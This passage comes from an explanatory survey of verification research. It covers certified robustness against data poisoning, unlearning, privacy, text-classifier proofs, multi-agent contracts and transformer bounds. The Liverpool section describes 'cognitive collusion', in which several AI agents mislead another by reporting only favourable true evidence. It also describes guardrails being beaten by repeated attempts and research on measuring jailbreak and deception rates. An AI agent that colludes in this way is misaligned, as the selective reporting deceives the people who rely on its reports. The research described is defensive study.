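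Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, a measure of error. For example, a model with one weight w and one label y might have the loss (w − y)²/2, whose gradient is w − y. Training starts at w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5, and an attacker can set y anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. The gradient lies between 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Subtracting half of it from 0.5 gives a new weight between 0.7 and 0.8, which is exact.
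2. The gradient now lies between 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The lowest new weight is 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75 and the highest is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.

The true range after the second step is only 0.8 to 0.95. The new weight equals half the old weight plus half the label, so an error in the old weight should shrink by half. Interval arithmetic does not track this dependence, just as it does not track the dependence between neurons that share inputs. In this example, the true range never becomes wider than 0.2, but the computed range is more than 11 wide after ten steps.

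Real training averages gradients over a batch of examples, and an attacker usually controls only some of them. For each weight, the method assumes that the attacker picks the examples that move that weight furthest. This is sound but pessimistic, since a real attacker has to choose the same examples for all the weights. If the attacker can insert any examples they like, the gradients could be arbitrarily large, so training has to clip every gradient to a fixed range. If that range is −0.1 to 0.1, replacing 100 examples in a batch of 10,000 can shift the average gradient in the first step by at most 100 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.002. In a batch of 1,000, it could shift by ten times as much. This is one reason the method works best with large batches and short training.

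The guarantees assume that the order of the data, the starting weights and the training settings stay the same. These are substantial restrictions, since even a new random seed violates them. Sosnin and colleagues say that relaxing the assumptions is possible but requires more computation and gives looser bounds.

Solving an exact optimisation problem avoids the precision lost with intervals. On a toy dataset of 128 points, with a 10-weight model and one label that the attacker could flip, the computed ranges had a total width of 339.7 with intervals and 15.3 with the exact method. However, the exact method took 54 minutes, compared with about 2 seconds for intervals, so it is too slow for most networks.

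### Poisoning, unlearning and privacy

Sosnin and colleagues studied poisoning in a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They retrained only its last layer, on batches of 6,000 scans that included 3,000 of a newly added disease. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 of those 3,000 before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before retraining. Changes to the images were harder to guard against. Even without poisoning, an attacker who altered scans when the model was in use could bring the guaranteed accuracy on them below 50% by changing each pixel by 0.009.

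Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training on digits with Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data among thousands of models and combines their votes, so that each poisoned example affects only one vote. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computing, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds for one model. Sosnin and colleagues also had to reduce each image to 32 numbers to get useful limits on this task.

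Unlearning is the removal of someone's data from a model, for example after a legal request. If a prediction is the same for every weight in the reachable set, retraining without up to n examples would not change it. A company could perhaps keep a model online while it processes removal requests, as long as there were fewer than n. However, the model would still contain the data until the company retrained it, and Sosnin and colleagues say their method fits neither of the standard definitions of unlearning. They tested this use only on a toy dataset of 3,000 points.

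The evidence for privacy is stronger. Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to each prediction. The amount of noise is normally set for the worst case, in which one record flips the answer from 0 to 1. If the answer provably stays the same after n records are replaced, the sensitivity that sets the noise is at most e^(−βn), with β up to ε/6.

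For example, if ε = 2 and the answer is stable under 15 replacements, the sensitivity is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, instead of 1. The standard worst-case noise would flip the released answer about 18% of the time, compared with about 1.3% for the noise that the certificate allows. In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, the method kept accuracy close to that of the model without noise at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard approach needed. The method doesn't help near the boundary between two labels, where one record might change the answer.

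### From stable training to unseen data

In October 2026, Wicker's group applied reachable sets to generalisation, the problem that Huang's lab had studied with PAC-Bayesian bounds. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) starts from the idea that a model is unlikely to have memorised its training data if swapping one example barely changes its errors. Earlier researchers derived limits on such changes by hand, usually by assuming that the loss function was smooth or convex. Abstract Gradient Training can compute these limits for a particular network and training procedure.

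A limit for one dataset gives little information about other datasets of the same kind. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also compute limits on how much one more swap could matter after k examples have changed. They multiply each limit by e^(−βk), take the largest result, and multiply that by a correction. With n training examples, β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the correction is about 3.9 regardless of n.

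Suppose there are 2,500 examples and, after k swaps, one more swap can change the average loss by at most 0.001 × (k + 1). The largest discounted value of this bound is about 0.019, at k = 49. The average gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data is then at most 0.019 × 3.9, or about 0.07.

In their experiments, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound bounds. Some of the older numerical estimates were below the true gap, so they were not valid bounds. The tests included detecting hate speech with the language models Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but the researchers certified only a small classifier with 16 hidden neurons on top of each frozen model. The bounds became looser with more layers. The main theorem bounds the average gap over all the datasets one might have drawn. A developer usually wants to know the gap for the model at hand, and the paper's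 bound on that is much looser.

### Laurenti: control under noise

Laurenti's work in Delft uses probability bounds for systems that act repeatedly. One paper linking it to the Oxford work is *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), on which Laurenti worked with Wicker and Patane. In that paper, a Bayesian neural network predicts how a system will move, and the aim is to find a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region.

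One can compute such a limit backwards from the target. Suppose a robot in cell B reaches the target on its next move with probability at least 0.9. From cell A, it moves to B with probability at least 0.8 and straight to the target with probability at least 0.1. From A, it therefore reaches the target within two moves with probability at least 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

BNN-DP, which Steven Adams, Patane, Morteza Lahijanian and Laurenti published in 2023, applies this backward calculation to the layers of a Bayesian network. Wicker and colleagues explain that it bounds the neurons' values instead of dividing up the weight space, so it avoids having to cover millions of weights with boxes. Adams and colleagues reported that it improved both tightness and speed by up to four orders of magnitude. The method works only for decision robustness, because it tracks the average rather than the share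 of networks that are safe.

The same four researchers later approximated Bayesian neural networks with mixtures of Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and easier to analyse. Mathematicians already knew that certain infinitely wide networks behave like a single Gaussian process. The new method works for networks of finite size and limits the approximation error at a chosen set of inputs.

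For control, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) combines two older techniques, finite abstractions and barrier functions. A finite abstraction divides the possible states into cells and bounds the probability of moving between them, as in the robot example. This can be precise, but dividing each of six variables into ten parts produces a million cells. A barrier function, which needs no grid, assigns each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. If the number is 0.02 at the start and rises by at most 0.001 per step on average, the probability of becoming unsafe within 50 steps is at most 0.02 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.07. However, a suitable function can be hard to find, and the resulting bound can be loose.

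### Patane: networks at low precision

Patane's 2025 work with Wicker is on networks that use low-precision numbers to save memory and energy. Rounding changes the weights, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the one a device runs. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, storing them in 8 bits allows 256 evenly spaced values, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067.

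A box of weights like those in the Oxford method can contain both the original and the rounded network, so one proof could cover both. At 4 bits the box would be about 17 times as wide as at 8 bits, which would make the proof much more likely to fail. Low-precision hardware also rounds the values of the neurons, and the proof would not cover that error.

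## From text classifiers to language-model agents: La Malfa and the Liverpool lab

La Malfa's doctoral work applied the Oxford group's methods to networks that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive. The methods had to change because they rely on the distance between an original input and an altered one, which is a poorer guide to meaning in text than in images.

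### Why small distances mislead in text

A network can't calculate with words directly, so it first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts often have similar embeddings. "Good" and "bad" both often follow "the movie was", so their embeddings can be similar.

Suppose "bad" is at distance 0.1 from "good" and "nice" is at distance 0.2. A certificate with a radius of 0.2 around "the movie was good" covers "the movie was nice" but also "the movie was bad", so a network could get that certificate only by mislabelling the bad review.

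Words are also discrete. A vocabulary of 10,000 words occupies 10,000 isolated points in the embedding space, and almost all of the space between them matches no word. As La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) pointed out in *The King is Naked*, a verifier that covers a whole region also has to cover the points that match no word. If the classifier mislabels one of these, the proof fails, even though nobody could type that input.

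### Safe radii and explanations for text classifiers

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) computed upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius. For the upper bound, they used Monte Carlo tree search, as DeepGame had for images. The search replaces one word, then two, and so on, choosing replacements from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words and filtering out those that don't fit the grammar. For the lower bound, they adapted two existing tools based on linear bound propagation.

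In the review "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the label from positive to negative. Some other changes the search found are less convincing as errors. In one negative review, it replaced "horrible" and "horribly" with "gratifying" and "decently", so a different label may have been correct.

For single-word changes to short film reviews, with each word represented by 50 numbers, the lower limit averaged 0.7% of the embedding's diameter and the upper limit averaged 65%. Part of this gap arises because La Malfa and colleagues set the upper limit to the full diameter when their search found no successful replacement for a word.

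The proofs were much stronger for small embeddings. With the simplest type, the average lower limit was 28% of the diameter at five numbers per word, but only 0.2% at 100. For some words in longer reviews, the lower limit exceeded the diameter, which proves that no replacement for any one of them could change the label. But the models with the strongest proofs captured the least meaning, because their simple embeddings record little more than whether a word is positive or negative.

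La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues next used proofs to explain a label. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), they looked for the smallest set of words that, if left unchanged, keeps the label the same under any allowed change to the other words. VeriX later used proofs to explain labels for images, but it does not guarantee the smallest set.

One of their two algorithms uses failed explanations to find the smallest valid one. Suppose that changing words 1 and 3 together can flip the label, and so can changing words 3 and 4. Any valid explanation must then include at least one word from each pair, and the smallest set that does so is word 3 alone. The algorithm uses a verifier to check whether keeping word 3 fixed is enough to guarantee the label. If it is, no smaller explanation exists. If not, the verifier returns another set of words that can flip the label,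 and the algorithm repeats the search with that set included.

La Malfa and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, a popular tool that searches for words that preserve the label in nearly all random tests. For one type of network, the explanations from Anchors preserved the label of film reviews 99.6% of the time on average, but only 12.5% of them were provably robust, and for another type none were. Anchors was not built to give such guarantees, so the comparison is a little unfair. The robustness check allowed changes anywhere in a box around each word's nearest neighbours, and most of that box is empty space, so some of the failures may not involve real words.

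The method can also detect bias. If every explanation contains a certain word, the label depends on that word. In two film reviews, every robust explanation contained a proper name, which shouldn't decide whether a review is positive.

### Replacing distance with rules of language

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska proposed defining robustness with a linguistic rule instead of a distance. The rule, such as negation, turns one text into many others. A model with ordinary accuracy p is semantically robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model has to get at least 85% of the new texts right.

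The new texts may be paraphrases, but they don't have to keep the original meaning. For example, "the movie was good" can be paired with "it is false that the movie is good". The model passes on this pair only if its label changes, whereas conventional robustness requires the same label for every allowed input.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks of about 40,000 parameters that classified roughly 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly. On negated sentences, the four types of network averaged between 40% and 48%, worse than random guessing. Training with interval bound propagation, which makes a network more robust in the conventional sense, did not reliably help. It reduced one type's accuracy on sentences that mix praise and criticism from 47% to below 30%, but raised another's accuracy on negation from 38% to as much as 50%. BERT, a larger model pretrained on a large amount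 of general text, reached 79% on negation with about the same accuracy on ordinary reviews.

This kind of test only requires running the model, so it works for language models far too large for a verifier. However, it measures accuracy on a sample of sentences and proves nothing about the rest.

### La Malfa's work on language models and agents

La Malfa's later work follows this approach. In 2025, Fangru Lin, La Malfa and colleagues published ReDial, a set of more than 1,200 reasoning problems in both Standardized English and African American Vernacular English. Speakers of the dialect rewrote the problems, keeping their meaning the same. Almost all the language models they tested were notably brittle on the dialect versions. Another 2025 paper, with Jabez Magomere as first author, tested whether fact-checking systems still recognise a false claim after people edit it. The best fixes improved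 robustness by up to 17 percentage points.

La Malfa's 2026 papers list two affiliations, Oxford and the Institute for Decentralized AI, and are mostly about models that interact with each other.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, asked how people can compare models on problems too hard for people to check. They had eight models each write one question and a proposed answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other models first looked for errors in each question and its proposed answer, and questions with confirmed errors were removed. They then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote the question could accept an answer or point to a specific error in it. Other models judged any dispute, and a person decided if they were not unanimous. Checking one alleged error is usually much easier than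 checking a whole proof.

Marro and colleagues used the results to estimate a strength β for each model and a difficulty θ for each question. A model wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β)), which is 50% if the two are equal and 88% if β is higher by 2. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three existing mathematics benchmarks. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, replaced the human judges.

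The remaining guarantee is one-sided. If the judge never confirms a false error, a confirmed error proves the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still be wrong. According to a stronger model, about 4% of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) studied whether contracts and fines are enough to make selfish agents reach the best total outcome in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. The first author, Xuanqiang Angelo Huang, is at ETH Zürich.

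Suppose two agents share a project under a contract, and it is possible to check whether each one contributes but not how hard it works. Working hard subtracts 3 from an agent's payoff and adds 2 to the payoff of each agent, including its own. The agent that works hard loses 1 while the pair gains 1, so a selfish agent won't do it. If each agent instead maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff, working hard changes this sum by −1 + λ, so an agent with λ above 1 will work hard even though the contract can't require it.

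Huang and colleagues proved that some loss remains under every contract if every contract leaves situations where no best outcome is stable. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its own action. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how well the assumption can be justified in a particular setting. The assumption can hold when agents' effort is hidden, but it fails if a contract can cover everything that matters.

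They also had five language models play games with hidden effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for reaching the best total outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

| Contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to help the group |
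|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 60 points between selfish and helpful agents under an enforced contract. But the helpful agents had been told to do almost exactly what the score measures. The middle column suggests that contracts account for most of the improvement in models without such an instruction, even if nobody enforces them. The theorem is about the mathematical game and does not guarantee that a language model will follow a prompt. A single selfish agent can also make cooperation collapse.

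Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 20 models could make matching choices without communicating, such as picking the same number from 1 to 100. The models often did as well as people, but did worse on questions that depended on culture. Asking for the most culturally relevant option helped, while more reasoning did not. The paper sets out mathematical conditions under which players settle on a single obvious choice, but language models may not meet them. In one test, models guessed where missing hikers had been found. Prompts about salient places reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres when the hiker was near an obvious landmark or route, but by only 11 metres at best over all 65 cases. The researchers had sorted the cases using maps that showed the true location, so a rescue team couldn't know in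 advance when the prompts would help.

### Guardrails, unlearning and collusion at Liverpool

Huang's University of Liverpool page describes a similar move towards language models and agents. In 2024 the lab published a position paper on guardrails, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs. If an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter misses 5% of harmful answers, the pair misses 0.5% if their errors are independent. Even at that low rate, someone who makes 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Many filters are themselves text classifiers, so a certificate for small changes in the embedding wouldn't cover a rephrased request.

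FALCON, an unlearning method from 2025, is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. Wicker's group studied a different problem, which was whether a prediction would stay the same if a limited number of training examples were removed. Hazardous knowledge may come from many sources, and people can ask for it in so many ways that testing can't prove that no question would bring it out, though it can show that some of it remains.

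In 2026 the lab described a threat it calls cognitive collusion, in which several agents mislead another using only true evidence. For example, if a product passed five tests and failed five, the agents could report only the passes without saying anything false. A filter that checks each statement separately would accept every report. Detecting the problem requires looking at the whole exchange and at what the agents left out.

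Huang presents this research as part of extending certification to language models, but does not claim a certificate for any of these three projects there.

### Estimating very rare failures

The lab has a grant from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads, to estimate the probability of rare events. The intended applications are jailbreaks, where someone gets a model to bypass its safety restrictions, and deceptive social behaviour by AI agents.

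If a failure happens once in a million runs, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − 0.000001)^n. This falls to 5% at about three million runs, so it takes that many runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. At ten seconds per run, that is almost a year of computing for one version of one agent. A single failure would mean starting again with a larger sample.

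One standard way to reduce the computation is to split a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose a failure has six stages, and a run has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each stage from the one before. The overall probability is again one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, each starting where earlier runs left off, 6,000 partial runs could estimate it with a standard error of about 23% under ideal conditions. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

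It can be hard to tell how close a conversation with a language model is to failure. If a failure can happen without passing through the chosen stages, the estimate may be far too low. The estimate also depends on how often each kind of request occurs, and an attacker can choose the rare ones. The guarantee is therefore statistical and applies to an assumed pattern of use rather than to every possible conversation.

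### RobustifAI

RobustifAI, the European project that Huang coordinates, runs from 2025 to 2028. Its partners come from 11 countries and include Collins Aerospace, Siemens and Thales. The project aims to combine generative AI with logic and formal verification, and to build systems that can detect when they have made false statements or when conditions have changed. It also aims to involve affected people throughout development.

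The University of Liverpool page lists three use cases, which focus on robustness to operating conditions in autonomous driving, to users in service robots for patient care, and to technical problems in cybersecurity operations centres. As of April 2026, the page reported no experimental results from the project, but it announced a RobustifAI workshop in Bremen for that August.

### Direct proofs for transformers

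Language models are usually transformers, networks that use attention to set how much each word influences the others. Attention scores each word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

This is difficult for interval bound propagation. Suppose a network attends to two words whose scores can each be anything from 0 to 1. Each attention weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words carry the value 1, the weighted sum is always 1, but interval bound propagation gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46 because it doesn't use the fact that the weights add up to 1.

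Wu has worked on this problem at Stanford. Stanford's list of Wu's publications includes a 2023 paper on convex bounds for softmax, which are limits that optimisation programs can handle efficiently. It also includes *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, a 2026 paper with Pei Huang as first author. Abstract interpretation means calculating with shapes that enclose all possible values, the simplest being intervals. A verifier can adjust parameterised shapes to look for a tighter fit.

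Size also makes the problem harder. Attention usually compares every pair of words, so a review of 25 words requires 625 comparisons in each attention unit, while a document of 1,000 words requires a million. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 370,000 times as many as the Bayesian traffic-sign network that Wicker and colleagues certified. Researchers have certified image models with a billion parameters, but those models were built to have a small, known Lipschitz constant. Without limits on the input, standard attention has no such constant, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.
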